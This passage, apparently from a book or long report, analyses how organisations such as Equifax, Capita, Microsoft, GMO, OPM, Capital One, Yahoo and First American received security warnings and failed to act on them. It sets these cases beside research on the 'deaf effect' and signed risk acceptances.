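Equifax had better grounds to contest the committee's judgement that the breach was "entirely preventable". Installing the patch before 13 May would have closed the route the attackers took, but they might still have found another way into a company with so many other overdue patches.

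### Capita's test reports

The ICO, the British regulator that fined Capita, had also penalised Equifax. CyberScoop reported a fine of $664,000 in September 2018 over the data of 15 million people in the UK. Seven years later, the ICO fined Capita far more, partly for how the company had handled its testers' findings.

Equifax had sent its warning to hundreds of people who had no use for it. At Capita, business units managed their own tests, so one unit might not hear about a weakness it shared with another. Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach* explains that recommendations relevant to the whole network reached only one part of it.

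A business unit can fix the problem in its own report and still leave the company exposed. Suppose testers find that a powerful administrator account can log on to ordinary servers in the pensions business, and the head of IT there changes the settings and closes the finding. Accounts in another unit work the same way, but its managers have not seen the report, so an intruder who starts there can steal the same kind of login. Something like this happened at Capita, where one unit fixed the weakness and another left it open.

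Capita also tested too rarely. According to the ICO, systems that processed millions of records went through a penetration test when Capita first commissioned them and never again. That test couldn't reveal weaknesses that appeared later, as staff changed settings, connected the systems to others and gave more people access. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breach affecting over 6 million people* notes that the regulator accepted that testing everything might be impractical for such a large organisation, but expected Capita to choose which systems to test by the amount and sensitivity of their data. The ICO also wanted each relevant legal entity to receive any lesson that could affect the whole network.

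According to HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches*, the ICO fined two of those entities, the parent company Capita plc (£8 million) and its pensions subsidiary (£6 million), after starting from a combined £58 million. The ICO evidently did not think Capita's division into separate businesses excused either of them.

Capita's warning in March 2023 did reach the people responsible for dealing with it. The alert came within minutes and went to the security operations centre, but Capita took 58 hours to respond. London Loves Business' *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breach* mentions that the software took some automated action straight away. Perhaps that made the alert look less urgent, but the shortage of analysts is a simpler explanation. They had more alerts than they could handle, and a clearer assignment of duties would not have helped them much.

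### Getting someone to accept a warning

A warning is accepted only when a recipient says that the problem is theirs and what they will do about it. Equifax's security team sent its warning within a day of the government's notice, and its records could have shown who was on the mailing list. But nobody had agreed to patch the dispute portal.

The team could have asked every recipient in charge of a system to reply with one of three answers: the system did not use Struts; they had installed the patch, and the system now ran a stated version; or they could not install it by the deadline, and a named person had accepted the risk of waiting. On 11 March the team would have had a list of systems for which nobody had replied. The developer's manager would have had to find out whether the developer's team used Struts before replying, and the obvious person to ask was the developer.

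This procedure could still have failed. Equifax had no full inventory of its systems, so the team could have collected an answer for every system it knew about and still missed one. A manager in a hurry could also reply "not affected" without checking. And a large company receives far more notices about flaws than its staff could answer individually, so it would have to reserve the procedure for the most serious ones. The Struts flaw would have qualified, because Equifax's policy treated it as critical.

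It was still reasonable to email everyone on 9 March, since a mass email may be the quickest way for a company to locate a flaw. The mistake was to treat the email as an instruction that someone would carry out, rather than as a question about who had Struts. The security team remained responsible for the warning until it had the answers.

Naming an owner in advance is also fairer than what happened to Payne. Someone who knows that a system is theirs can ask for staff and downtime to patch it, and can refuse the job if they don't get them. Payne didn't learn that Equifax held him responsible for the email until about seven months after he received it, too late to do anything about the flaw.

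For a weakness like Capita's, the owner also needs authority over more than one business unit. The head of IT in the pensions business could repair the pensions servers but could not change how administrators logged on elsewhere. To track repairs across the company, as Capita's standard required, the CISO's security office would have needed copies of every report and someone who could tell another unit's managers that a finding from the pensions business applied to them too.

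## Warnings weighed against revenue, deadlines and uninterrupted service

Naming an owner for each system, which Equifax failed to do, gets warnings to someone who can act on them. But that person may understand a warning and still give priority to retaining customers, meeting a launch date or keeping a service running. On the available evidence, people at Microsoft and at the Japanese internet company GMO did this for years, until attackers got in.

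### A login weakness at Microsoft

Andrew Harris joined Microsoft in 2014 after nearly seven years at the US Defense Department, where he had become an expert in how people log in to computer systems. In 2016 he was investigating a break-in at a large American technology company. The intruders had entered the company's cloud almost without trace. After months of research he found a weakness in a Microsoft product that would make such an attack possible. He told his story to the news organisation ProPublica, which published it in 2024.

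The product, Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), lets employees log in once and then use nearly all their work programs, including those in the cloud. It issues each user a digital token, and the cloud services accept any token with the right signature. Harris realised that an intruder who stole the signing key could forge tokens and pose as any employee, even one with the highest level of access. The victim's logs would show only what looked like ordinary user activity. But the key was on a server on the customer's premises, so the intruder first had to break into the customer's network and reach that server. Much of the later argument was about how much less serious this made the weakness.

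Harris first told his boss, Nick DiCola, who sent him to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that receives reports of weaknesses and decides which need fixing. Harris says the response team declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server, and that this server was the "security boundary" regardless of what the attacker did in the cloud afterwards. Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time.

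Harris then went to the team in charge of the login products. He knew a full repair would take time, so he proposed that Microsoft tell customers, as a stopgap, to switch off the feature that carried a single login over to the cloud. "Everyone violently agreed with me that this is a huge issue," he recalled, but he said they opposed moving quickly just as strongly.

Harris says a product manager raised several objections. Announcing the weakness would alert attackers to it. Government rules required federal employees to log in with smart cards, which would no longer have worked for cloud services. This could alienate the federal government, one of Microsoft's largest customers, when Microsoft wanted a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars. A second login would also have removed an advantage Microsoft had over Okta, a rival whose users already had to log in twice. Harris says the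 manager told him this "was a business decision, not a technical one", and that the team was planning a replacement for AD FS. It was unclear when customers would get it.

Two outside companies later raised the same problem. In 2017 the security firm CyberArk publicly described the weakness, named it Golden SAML, and published a demonstration that attackers could learn from. Harris and a colleague then worked out that a forged token would also get an intruder past multifactor authentication, the extra check, such as a texted code, that many organisations rely on. In March 2019 two researchers from Mandiant, which had examined the Equifax breach, showed at a conference in Germany how an attack would work and released their tools. Mandiant said it had notified Microsoft beforehand.

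Harris says he took CyberArk's article to both teams, and both stood by their decisions. He appealed to his superiors, including the vice president for cloud security, who also oversaw the response team. They told him to take the problem back to that team. He raised it with the vice president one last time when he left Microsoft in August 2020.

Four months later, news broke of a Russian espionage campaign against American government agencies. The attackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, the software company that the SEC later sued, which gave them access to many of its customers' networks. Nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software, so the attackers evidently had other ways in. Once inside, they forged login tokens at some organisations, as Harris had feared. According to ProPublica, they used the weakness to take data from the agency that maintains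 the US nuclear weapons stockpile and to get into dozens of Treasury email accounts. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single-login feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

### Microsoft's answer, and how far to believe Harris

Microsoft did not dispute the account when ProPublica asked about it. It said that its assessment of the weakness "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". It also said that, when deciding what to fix first, it considers how much disruption customers might face, how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, and what other protection is available.

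Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had been more combative in 2021. He told Congress that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He also said they had used Golden SAML in only 15%, or nine, of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then. He acknowledged that there were certainly other victims. In written testimony he said that Microsoft's security staff had learnt of the technique when CyberArk published it. This conflicts with Harris's claim that he had warned the company earlier. DiCola's memory of sending Harris to the response team supports that claim.

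Harris is not a neutral witness. He now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, and it had bruised his ego to see CyberArk get the credit for his discovery. Three people who worked with him at the time remember him complaining about the product team, so he did not make up the dispute after the hack, but they heard the team's reasons from him. The product manager and his director did not return ProPublica's calls, so the most damaging detail, the Pentagon contract, rests mainly on Harris's memory of conversations several years earlier. Microsoft did not deny that detail, which counts for something, since a large company normally would if it could.

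Microsoft's staff had reasons to put off the repair even without the contract. Former employees said product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features. Nate Warfield, who worked in the response team from 2016, said people in the cloud division were promoted for launching something new, not for fixing "a bunch of security bugs". The response team was understaffed and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. Dustin Childs, another former member, said the team learnt to look for ways to close cases as "won't fix" and often put off repairs until the next version of a product, which could be years away.

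Bill Gates had told staff in a 2002 memo to choose security over new features. Former employees said that product teams listened more to the response team at first, but that its influence later faded. If they are right, the memo had less effect in the long run than the pay system.

### The review board's verdict on a separate attack

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives some independent support for this picture. In May and June 2023, hackers the board linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They too used forged tokens, signed in this case with Microsoft's own key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off because strengthening the system for consumer keys proved unexpectedly difficult.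 The key still worked more than two years later, and a second flaw let the hackers use it on business accounts as well as consumer ones. Microsoft could not tell the board how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and described "a corporate culture that deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It reached this judgment partly because other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft for being slow to correct its public explanation of the attack. The company admitted to the board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it until the following March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

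The board suggested that Microsoft consider pausing new cloud features until it had substantially improved security, so that the two would not compete for resources. Harris and his former colleagues described the same conflict. However, the board's report cannot confirm what the product manager told Harris about AD FS. The board also blamed Microsoft's culture, which is a vague cause, and it was judging the company just after a serious breach. Microsoft has since promised reforms.

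The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have passed for normal. Like the analysts at Target, the staff faced an ambiguous alert. They investigated it and contacted Microsoft the day after the first signs of trouble. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, so customers on cheaper plans could not have set up the same alert. Here too, Microsoft's commercial choices affected its customers' security.

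### Thirty months at GMO

GMO Internet Group sells internet services in Japan, including web hosting and cybersecurity. Its Onamae.com Desktop Cloud business rents out remote computers on which customers run automated currency trading. News On Japan's *GMO President Apologizes Over Cyberattack* reports that the company confirmed an attack on this service on 20 October 2026. Information leaked, and customers found transactions they did not remember making. GMO counted more than 26,000 cases, and the attack affected dozens of securities firms and other businesses, according to ABC News' *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation* (2026).

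In April 2024, experts at GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a security company owned by GMO, told GMO about problems with its systems. Jiji Press's *GMO Internet Chief Admits Security Flaws Flagged 2 Years Ago* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, admitted at a press conference on 2 November that the company had not done enough about them. GMO said it had prioritised keeping its services stable. It also said it had lacked the analysis to decide which security work should come first across the group, and that nobody had reported the issue to Kumagai.

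The company responded to the warning with four emergency maintenance operations, which did not prevent the attack. Kumagai wrote on his blog on 25 October that staff had been working through the experts' points, but cautiously, because they had other priorities and were worried about interrupting the service. He conceded that the work had not been thorough or fast enough, and that the attackers had exploited the gap. Okada (岡田, 2026) notes in *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ*, an article for the Japanese news site ITmedia, that Kumagai did not say what the experts had found or explain the delay in detail.

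The attackers claimed on their own website that they got in through careless settings, such as a single administrator account shared by all the rented computers. GMO has not confirmed this, and criminals have reasons to make a victim look foolish. If the claim is true, GMO neglected a basic precaution, and it is harder to believe that caution required the repair to take two and a half years.

GMO's two reasons are hard to reconcile. If nobody had compared the flaws across the group, nobody could have concluded that uninterrupted service mattered more than fixing these ones. It seems more likely that GMO put stability first by default. A manager who takes a trading service offline for repairs will hear from angry customers the same day, but the attack the repair would prevent may never come. If he considers only the immediate consequences, he will put off the repair every time, even if he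 never decides to leave the flaw open for thirty months.

Kumagai took a 30% pay cut for three months, which is 7.5% of a year's pay, and other executives took smaller cuts. GMO promised to compensate customers for their losses and to pay every customer 5,000 yen (about $30) as a goodwill gesture. It also said the attackers had used ransomware and that it had refused to pay them.

Much of the criticism concerned Kumagai's response. In his blog post, he asked the government to use its new powers of "active cyber defence", under which the police and the armed forces can disable an attacker's systems. Many people on social media accused him of passing off a management failure as a national problem, which he denied. Honda (本田, 2026) argued in *【組織の重大欠陥】侵入口も原因も不明*, an article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, that GMO plainly had its priorities wrong. The press conference lasted three and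 a half hours but focused on Kumagai's view of life and the difficulties of the AI age. GMO was still investigating how the attackers had got in and could not yet explain a lapse of two and a half months.

GMO's account is therefore provisional. Its admission that it had received warnings from its own experts is probably reliable, because it embarrasses the company, but the statement that nobody told Kumagai, who runs the company, needs more checking because it protects him.

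### The deaf effect

Researchers use the term "deaf effect" for decision-makers carrying on despite bad news they have received. The term comes from studies of troubled software projects, in which auditors said they had warned managers who then ignored them or, in some cases, got rid of them. The deaf effect is the counterpart of the mum effect, in which people withhold bad news.

*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) reports an early experiment in which participants played someone in charge of a project that an auditor had reported to be in trouble. The researchers varied the auditor's credibility. Participants found the report more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. The gender of the person reporting the bad news also affected how relevant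 it seemed.

In a follow-up experiment, Cuellar (2007, *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*) had 105 undergraduates each play a project leader who had just heard about serious problems. They had to launch the system or delay it for more tests, while management pressed for a launch. This time the experiment also varied whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job. Both the messenger's role and credibility affected whether participants thought the message relevant. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, similarly found that people disregarded bad news from someone who lacked credibility or had no formal duty to report it. In his dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), Cuellar added that decision-makers were more likely to dismiss a warning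 if they overestimated their control over events or saw their workplace as highly political.

In later experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (*Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, 2016) found that participants judged a project to be riskier and were less willing to continue it when they saw the person warning them as a partner. The effect was weaker when the experimenters described the outcomes as losses rather than gains, and stronger when participants felt they had a lot of control over the project.

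*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* tested whether support from top management helps auditors persuade people. Its 93 participants, accounting students in Belgium, imagined running a software project at an insurance company after an internal auditor, Mr Johnson, had advised them to change course. Some read that Johnson had a long history of helping project teams, and others that he worked against them to expose their failings. The experiment also varied how much top management supported the auditors. Greater support made no significant difference overall. It helped when participants saw Johnson as an opponent, but it may have backfired when they saw him as a partner. Perhaps people resent pressure from above when they would have listened to a colleague anyway. Only 78 answers were usable, about 20 for each version of the story, so this result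 needs repeating.

These experiments were role-plays, mostly with students, and the accounting students had an average of about three months of work experience. Nobody stood to lose a bonus or a contract. The experiments are fairly good evidence that people judge a warning partly by who delivers it, but they cannot show how much that matters when heeding the warning would be expensive.

The standing of the person giving the warning does not seem to have been decisive at Microsoft or GMO. Harris was a recognised expert who had pioneered a method of detecting attacks. His standing was weaker in other ways, because judging product flaws was the response team's job and he was known for going outside the chain of command. GMO's experts were qualified to find weaknesses and had a professional duty to do so. The staff who ran the service accepted their points and started work on them, but this was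 not enough to prevent the breach.

The experiments explain Microsoft's response team better than its product team. The response team treated the weakness as outside the boundary it defended, which is close to finding a warning irrelevant. By Harris's account, the product team thought the warning was relevant and true. A more credible or friendlier messenger could not have changed the stopgap's cost to the business. Someone with different incentives would have had to weigh that cost against the risk to customers.

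### Deciding without the person who warned

Harris could object, but nobody needed his agreement. By his account, each group he approached considered only part of the problem. The response team asked whether the weakness fell within its definition. The product team considered how the stopgap would affect customers' convenience and Microsoft's sales. His superiors treated the matter as the response team's responsibility, although one of them was in charge of that team. Nobody had to decide whether millions of users should remain at risk without knowing it. Harris told ProPublica that there was no "inspector general-type thing" at Microsoft, meaning no independent official to whom he could have taken the dispute.

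It is easy to avoid an objection like Harris's on purpose, though there is no evidence that anyone at Microsoft did. Suppose Mira, the engineer at the ticket company, objects at a design meeting to giving a reseller access to all customer records. The head of sales drops the item. A month later he adds the same access to the reseller's contract renewal and describes it as an extension of an existing arrangement. The renewal goes to a meeting that includes nobody from security. Nobody has overruled Mira, and the minutes record no objection. The directors who approve the renewal may truthfully say later that they never heard of any concern.

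At GMO, the staff who ran the trading service did not inform Kumagai. They could judge how much trouble an interruption would cause them, but they were badly placed to compare that with the danger to the whole group. It is not yet clear whether they chose not to tell him or had no routine for doing so.

Microsoft's customers had no say either, although Harris told a few of them about the weakness himself. On a visit to the New York Police Department, he explained it to a senior IT official, Matthew Fraser, who agreed to switch off the single-login feature. Fraser confirmed the meeting to ProPublica. At least one large organisation, then, preferred the inconvenience once it knew about the risk, though other customers might have chosen differently, especially without an expert there to persuade them.

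### The case for waiting

Microsoft had defensible reasons not to act immediately. An intruder who has broken into one of an organisation's important servers can already do a lot of damage, and in 2017 it was not obvious that this weakness made things much worse. Before publication, CyberArk mentioned the weakness in a private chat of about ten security researchers from different companies, who asked what the big deal was. Their reaction supports Microsoft's claim that its assessment matched the industry's view, though such a small group is weak evidence of a consensus.

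The stopgap would also have had a security drawback, because federal employees could not have used their smart cards to reach the cloud. The response team had a great many other reports to handle, many from researchers as sure as Harris that theirs were urgent. Most of the weaknesses in those reports presumably never led to a famous breach, so nobody has interviewed the people who reported them.

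GMO also had some reason to be cautious. Taking the trading computers offline might have left customers unable to close their positions while the market moved against them. A botched repair could have caused the same problem without warning.

These arguments support a time-limited delay, during which the company reduces the danger in other ways and watches for changes. Smith told senators that customers who had taken five precautions would almost certainly have suffered very little damage. His point about interim protection is fair, but customers had less reason to take precautions against a danger Microsoft had not told them about.

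The case for waiting also weakened over time. The worry about alerting attackers made sense in early 2017, but much less after CyberArk published a demonstration, and very little after Mandiant released working tools. Microsoft could have warned its most exposed customers in confidence, as Harris warned the New York police, and let those who depended on smart cards keep the feature. Instead, customers waited for the replacement product, which Microsoft began offering in 2022, about five years after Harris says he first heard of it.

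### Signing for a delay

If waiting is sometimes right, a company needs a way to tell a considered delay from neglect. A signed risk acceptance with an expiry date can do this. For the old server at the ticket company, it might read as follows:

> A former contractor knows the password to the old ticket server, which holds 200,000 customer records. Replacing the server now would stop ticket sales for a day during the summer sale. Until we replace it, only computers in the office can connect to it, and Mira will check the login records every morning. I accept the risk until 15 September, or until the first login nobody can explain. Signed, the chief executive.

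The head of marketing, who had said "after the summer sale", might have wanted the same delay. But the written permission states what could go wrong and what the company is doing in the meantime. It is also signed by the chief executive, who has authority over both ticket sales and security. The permission runs out on 15 September, when the chief executive must either have the server replaced or sign again and give a reason.

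When a company delays silently, the person who gave the warning has to keep raising it, while those who prefer to wait need do nothing. Harris was in this position for about three years. If someone at Microsoft had signed a six-month acceptance of the risk in mid-2017, it would have come up for renewal about six times before he left. By the first renewal, CyberArk had published its article. By the fourth, Mandiant's tools were available and Harris had reported that forged tokens defeated multifactor authentication.

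A signed form might have changed nothing, because the signer might have renewed it every time. Harris says the product team reconsidered the issue after CyberArk's article and reached the same answer. But the form would at least have required a named executive to write in 2019 that the risk was still acceptable, which is harder than leaving an old decision alone.

An expiry date also needs to trigger some action. Microsoft's 2016 signing key kept working for more than two years after its planned retirement date. It is safer if, on the expiry date, the system stops working unless someone renews the permission, or the decision passes automatically to a more senior person.

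Signed acceptances can go wrong in other ways. A manager who receives dozens of them may sign without reading and renew them out of habit. An executive who remembers the SolarWinds lawsuit may not want to sign. The form can also make delay easier, because signing it takes less effort than fixing the problem.

It also matters who bears the risk. The ticket company's chief executive can accept a loss of sales, but the 200,000 customers would bear much of the harm if their records leaked. Microsoft's position was more awkward because attackers would use the weakness against its customers' networks. A Microsoft executive could have signed off on the delay to record who chose to wait, but could not have consented on those customers' behalf.

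## Warnings that auditors and executives received but did not resolve

The director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had to decide whether to tolerate a known security risk, a decision nobody at Microsoft had to make about customers' exposure to the login weakness. In November 2014, the agency's auditors advised her in writing to consider shutting down computer systems that lacked a valid security approval, but she kept them running. Intruders were already in the network. In June and July 2015, OPM announced that the intruders had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million people and background-investigation files on 21.5 million.

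Warnings also got close to the top of Capital One, Yahoo and First American, but the people in charge either did not follow them up or never heard the important part.

### Eight years of audits at OPM

OPM is the federal government's personnel department. It pays pensions to retired civil servants, and at the time it also investigated people who needed security clearances. Its Office of the Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog within the agency, must audit OPM's computer security every year. Michael Esser, who oversaw those audits, described their history to Congress in *OPM: Data Breach* (2015).

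In the audit for 2007, auditors reported that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lacked IT security policies. They classed this as a "material weakness", meaning a flaw so severe that the agency could not adequately protect its data. In 2009 they added that OPM had no central team to enforce such policies. Each department looked after its own systems, and the employees responsible for security often had no background in it and held another full-time job. The auditors repeated the finding every year until 2013.

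OPM then began to improve. In 2012 its director ordered it to hand security over to a central team of specialists. By 2014 OPM had only four of these specialists, covering 17 of its 47 major systems, but it had approved money for ten more. The auditors downgraded the finding to a "significant deficiency", which is one grade less severe.

OPM's record on authorising its computer systems was also getting worse. Every federal system needs an authorisation, which means that assessors check its security thoroughly and an official then formally agrees to run it and accept the remaining risks. OPM had to renew each authorisation every three years, but it missed the deadline for 11 of the 21 systems due in the 2014 fiscal year. Two of the 11 hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM ran itself, and two more belonged to the department that handled background investigations. The auditors' own office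 co-owned another, a database that tracked whether OPM had acted on audit recommendations.

OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) contained 29 recommendations, many left over from earlier years. The auditors had been telling OPM since 2008 to test every system's defences annually, but OPM had not completed a full round of tests in more than eight years. On 38 of the 47 systems, at least one repair was more than 120 days past the system owner's deadline. Like Equifax, OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases.

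The auditors thought a main cause of the lapsed authorisations was that system owners faced "no consequences" for them. They recommended that OPM judge owners partly on whether they met the security rules, and that the director consider shutting down systems without a valid authorisation.

### The director's reasons

The chief information officer's office replied that staff would keep authorisations current and that there would be "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". The office made clear that its priority was to keep operations running, but did not explain whether anyone had considered a shutdown, or for which systems.

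OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, took responsibility for the decision not to shut down the systems at a House Oversight Committee hearing in June 2015. In written testimony eight days later, *OPM Data Breach: Part II* (2015), she explained that a shutdown would have stopped payments to retirees and kept OPM from issuing new security clearances.

These were serious reasons, particularly for the two systems that hosted most of the others. Archuleta could also fairly say she had inherited the problem. She had directed nearly $70 million to new security controls over two years, and the new monitoring tools revealed the intrusion in April 2015.

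Her other argument to the committee, that the attackers were already inside when the auditors gave their advice, was weaker. Nobody at OPM knew this in November 2014, so it cannot have influenced her decision. It matters only to whether a shutdown would have helped. A shutdown would have come too late to keep the intruders out, though it might have limited what they could reach.

Archuleta's reasons were also mainly against closing all the systems at once. The auditors had asked her to consider a shutdown, so she could have closed a few less important systems, or set a date by which each owner had to obtain an authorisation. She didn't say in her testimony that OPM had considered the 11 systems one by one.

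She did say that only one of the systems still had an expired authorisation, because OPM had extended the others or given them a limited one. In April 2015 the chief information officer had issued a memo extending every authorisation that had already lapsed or would lapse by September 2016. OPM justified this by saying that it was about to move its systems to a new network, where they would all need fresh authorisations anyway. The auditors objected that the move was at least five years from completion, and that up to 23 systems could meanwhile go without a thorough check. OPM called the extension "risk-based", but the auditors answered in OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) that OPM could not have weighed the risks because it had not assessed them.

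They also asked the director to formally document any decision to keep an unassessed system running. The note by the ticket company's chief executive described the danger and the interim precautions, and it expired on a set date. OPM's extension had no set end date and was to last until the systems had moved to the new network. OPM also could not describe the dangers, because it had not assessed the systems.

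### Whether OPM could have prevented the theft

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), based on a year-long investigation by the committee's Republican staff, concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to heed repeated recommendations from the inspector general. SecurityWeek quoted the staff as calling this "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". The staff also alleged that the leaders had ignored their own director of IT security operations, who recommended a detection tool after an earlier intrusion in March 2014. OPM deployed the tool only after discovering the second intrusion a year later.

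Elsewhere in the report, the staff were more careful. In a passage quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016), they wrote that basic controls and quicker use of new tools could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated" the theft. The auditors, who had the best claim to feel vindicated, were even more cautious. They wrote that the attack "may have been impossible to prevent in even the most advanced network environment" and acknowledged that a system without a valid authorisation is not necessarily insecure.

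The auditors' findings about logins are probably more relevant to the theft than the missing authorisations. Federal rules required agencies to use smart-card logins on all their systems by the start of fiscal year 2012. By late 2014 most OPM staff needed a card to get onto the network, but none of the 47 major applications required one. Archuleta testified that the attackers had stolen the login details of privileged users. A card requirement would have made those details less useful, though attackers that skilled might have got round it.

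Archuleta resigned in July 2015, and OPM's security improved slowly after that. OPM OIG (2018) rated it at maturity level 2, and the auditors rated it at level 3 four years later.

In October 2026, two Marines filed a class-action lawsuit over a breach at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps personnel records for the US military (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before data breach, Marines' lawsuit says*). They have yet to prove their allegation that the Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before the breach. To judge it, a court would need dated audit reports on the systems that the attackers entered and the managers' written replies, as exist for OPM.

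### Capital One's auditors and directors

OPM's auditors gave clear warnings, but at Capital One, an American bank, the auditors were part of the problem, according to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In 2019 a hacker obtained personal information on about 100 million people from the bank's systems. The OCC fined the bank $80 million the following year, partly for being slow to correct its deficiencies (OCC, 2020).

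The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) traced the trouble to around 2015, when the bank moved its computing to the cloud without an effective process for assessing the risks. It criticised the internal auditors for failing to identify numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems, and for failing to report effectively on the weaknesses they did identify to the audit committee, the directors who oversee their work. The auditors did raise certain concerns, but the OCC found that the board had failed "to take effective actions to hold management accountable" for dealing with them.

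These findings take up only a few sentences of a settlement, and the bank neither admitted nor denied them. The OCC did not specify which concerns the auditors had raised, so the order does not show whether anyone had reported the weakness the hacker used.

The remedies are more detailed and suggest what the regulator thought was missing. Capital One had to set a date and name a responsible person for each corrective action. Managers had to explain to the board why they had not fixed important problems in the cloud systems on time. The auditors had to report late or failed repairs to the audit committee. If the bank left a gap in its controls open, someone had to approve accepting the risk. According to Chase, in *OCC Ends 2020 Capital One Consent Order*, the OCC later lifted the order because it thought the bank had made enough progress.

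Directors who receive a long list of audit findings will find it hard to press managers about any of them if the dangerous ones aren't marked. That may excuse Capital One's board for the problems its auditors missed or failed to highlight, but not for the concerns they did raise, if the OCC was right about those.

### Yahoo's 26 users

In late 2014, Yahoo's security team learnt that hackers working for a foreign state had attacked the accounts of 26 users. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Yahoo told those users and consulted law enforcement. The same attackers had stolen data from 500 million accounts, a theft Yahoo did not disclose until September 2016. An independent board committee then investigated who had known what, and Yahoo published a summary in its March 2017 annual filing.

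The security team knew the most. By December 2014 it understood that the attacker had taken copies of user database backups containing personal data, according to the part of the filing reproduced by finanzen.at (2017). It also knew at the time that the same attacker was breaking into accounts in 2015 and 2016 with forged cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in.

Senior executives and legal staff knew of the breach by late 2014. The committee found that certain executives "did not properly comprehend or investigate" everything that the security team knew. It could not tell how much people outside that team had heard about the stolen backups, or how much they had understood. It did not conclude that anyone had deliberately suppressed the information. It criticized the lawyers more strongly, finding that they had "sufficient information to warrant substantial further inquiry" and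 did not pursue it far enough, as Threatpost reported.

The committee blamed failures in "communication, management, inquiry and internal reporting", a list too broad to explain much. A more specific explanation may be that executives saw the breach as an attack on 26 users, which a company can deal with in a few weeks. Yahoo notified those users, went to the authorities and added significant new security measures, and the executives may well have thought the matter was finished. Somebody still had to ask what else the attacker had taken. The security team could have answered, since it already knew about the backup files. The lawyers had the most obvious reason to ask, because a company's duty to notify people depends on whose data it has lost.

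This account warrants caution because the filing gives the committee's conclusions without the emails or testimony behind them. A finding of deliberate concealment would also have been expensive for Yahoo, which was selling its main business to the telecommunications company Verizon. Still, the committee did fault senior people. Fox Business' *Yahoo Finds Failures By Senior Executives in Data-Breach Response* reports that the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, lost her 2016 cash bonus and the company's top lawyer resigned. Verizon paid $350 million less for the business.

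The committee could not establish how much the security team had passed on to the executives. If the team had told them plainly in writing that the attacker had copied the database backups, the committee would probably have found the message.

### First American's statement to investors

First American, a US company that insures property titles, shared documents from property sales through a program called EaglePro. Each document had its own web link. A design flaw dating from 2014 let anyone with one link open other people's documents by changing a few characters at the end of the link. The flaw exposed more than 800 million images, some showing Social Security numbers and financial information.

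A journalist told First American about the flaw on 24 May 2019. The company issued a press statement that evening and made a formal filing with the SEC on 28 May. According to the SEC (2021), the senior executives responsible for both did not know that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier.

The company's staff had discovered the flaw while testing its defences and finished their report on 11 January. They rated the flaw level 3, a medium risk, which company policy required them to fix within 45 days. But somebody entered it in the tracking system as level 2, a low risk with a 90-day limit. The SEC attributed this to a clerical error, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the site of the journalist who had reported the flaw.

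The error matters less than it first appears, because the flaw was still open six weeks after even the mistaken deadline. Counting from the date of the report, the correct deadline fell in late February and the mistaken one on 11 April. If the owner could not fix a weakness in time, company policy required the CISO to approve a waiver or accept the risk, but nobody asked for either. IDStrong's *First American Pays a $488,000 Data Breach Fine* reports the SEC's finding that the CISO first learnt of the January report on 24 May, the day the journalist called, and that the chief information officer learnt of it a day later.

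Both of them therefore knew about the report before the filing of 28 May, but the chief executive and the finance chief still did not. According to the SEC's order, quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* (2021), they "lacked certain information to fully evaluate the company's cybersecurity responsiveness". Unlike GMO's uninformed chief executive, they were only one step away from people who knew. A handful of senior people failed to share the information over four days when they were presumably discussing the flaw more than anything else. Perhaps those fixing the flaw had no use for a five-month-old report and did not realise that it changed what the company could tell investors.

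The SEC faulted only First American's procedures for getting information to the people who write its public statements. The penalty was $487,616, and the company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

New York's financial regulator had accused the company of much more in 2020. It alleged that after the test, First American reviewed only ten of the millions of exposed documents and so badly underestimated the problem (Mintz, 2020). If that is true, a careless investigation contributed to the low rating, along with the clerical slip. First American called the charges unreasonable, citing a review that had found its controls effective (Security Magazine). The eventual settlement covered only two violations, both concerning controls on who could see the data (Alston & Bird, *NYDFS Releases Consent Order in First Enforcement Action*). The claim about the ten documents is therefore still an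 allegation.

### How an audit finding stays open

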